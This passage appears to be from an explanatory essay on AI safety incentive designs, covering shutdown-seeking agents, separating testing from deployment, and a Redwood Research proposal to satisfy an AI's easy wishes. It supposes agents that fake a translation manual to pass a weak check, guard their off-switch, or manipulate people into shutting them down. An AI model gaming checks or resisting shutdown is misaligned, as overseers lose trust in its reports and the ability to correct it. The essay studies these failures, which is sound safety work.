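Goldstein and Robinson suggest avoiding the tax by separating development from deployment. Developers would first build shutdown-seeking AIs to test how safe their development process was. Once they had vetted the process thoroughly, they would use it to build AIs with other final goals, such as making paperclips, and deploy those. Developers would have many chances to get things right, and the deployed AIs would have no reason to manipulate anybody into switching them off. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that the deployed AIs would also lack the tripwire.

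The two-step method avoids the tax by giving up conditional shutdown for everyday work. It also changes the agent's goal, the most important thing, between testing and use. If training slightly garbled the wish for shutdown, the agent might still switch itself off, and the test would look like a success. The same error in a goal about paperclips could give an agent the coffee robot's reason to guard its switch. The tests might still be useful for other parts of the process, such as sandboxes and monitoring, where faults depend less on what the agent wants.

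### Satisfying the wish instead of withholding it

Under conditional shutdown, developers give an AI a wish that is easy to satisfy, the wish to be shut down, and then withhold shutdown until it finishes a task. Redwood Research proposes nearly the opposite, which is to grant an AI's wishes when they are easy to satisfy, such as a wish for high scores. A well-behaved AI would get almost all of what it wanted regardless of the quality of its work, and developers could add a small bonus for performance.

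The post compares such wishes to hunger. A hungry dog responds better to food, so it may try harder to do what its trainer asks, but only while it thinks obeying is the best way to get fed. If the trainer can't see it, or somebody has spilled food nearby, it is much less inclined to help. In conditional shutdown, the firm deliberately leaves the AI's wish unmet. A weak completion check is like a trainer who can't see the dog, and a gap in the barrier is like the spilled food.

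For work that is hard to check, the post suggests leaving out even the bonus and relying on the AI's other motives, so that quality doesn't depend on anyone's ability to verify it. The suggestion is meant for AI safety research, where mistakes could matter greatly and people may not be able to follow the work. The proposal assumes that the AI largely wants to help. If its other motives are hostile, satisfying the harmless motive leaves it freer to pursue them.

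The people who commented on the post before publication disagreed most about whether a satisfied AI would still be useful. It might get lazy and give up after its code failed the tests for the tenth time. Training could perhaps restore the effort, but might also make the AI care less about the reward. The post proposes measuring how much usefulness is lost before using the method widely, and acknowledges that developers might find the loss too great.

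The policy gets no work from a pure shutdown-seeking agent, because an agent certain to get the only thing it wants has no reason to do anything. It could work on an agent with ranked goals. In the earlier example, shutdown was worth 1,000 to the agent and a good manual was worth 10, and the agent faked the manual because boilerplate was two percentage points more likely to pass the check. Suppose the firm promises to shut it down on Friday whatever it hands in, provided nobody catches it tampering with anything. Boilerplate is then worth 1,000 and an honest translation 1,010, so the agent translates, even if nobody will read the result. If it doesn't mind when it is shut down, it also has no reason to try to get shut down sooner.

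This arrangement works only if the builders give the agent a real interest in good translations. When the firm can check the work well, it can use the agent's wish for shutdown as an incentive and may not need that interest. When the firm can't check the work, the wish gives the agent a reason to produce whatever the firm will accept, and only an interest in the task gives it a reason to do better.
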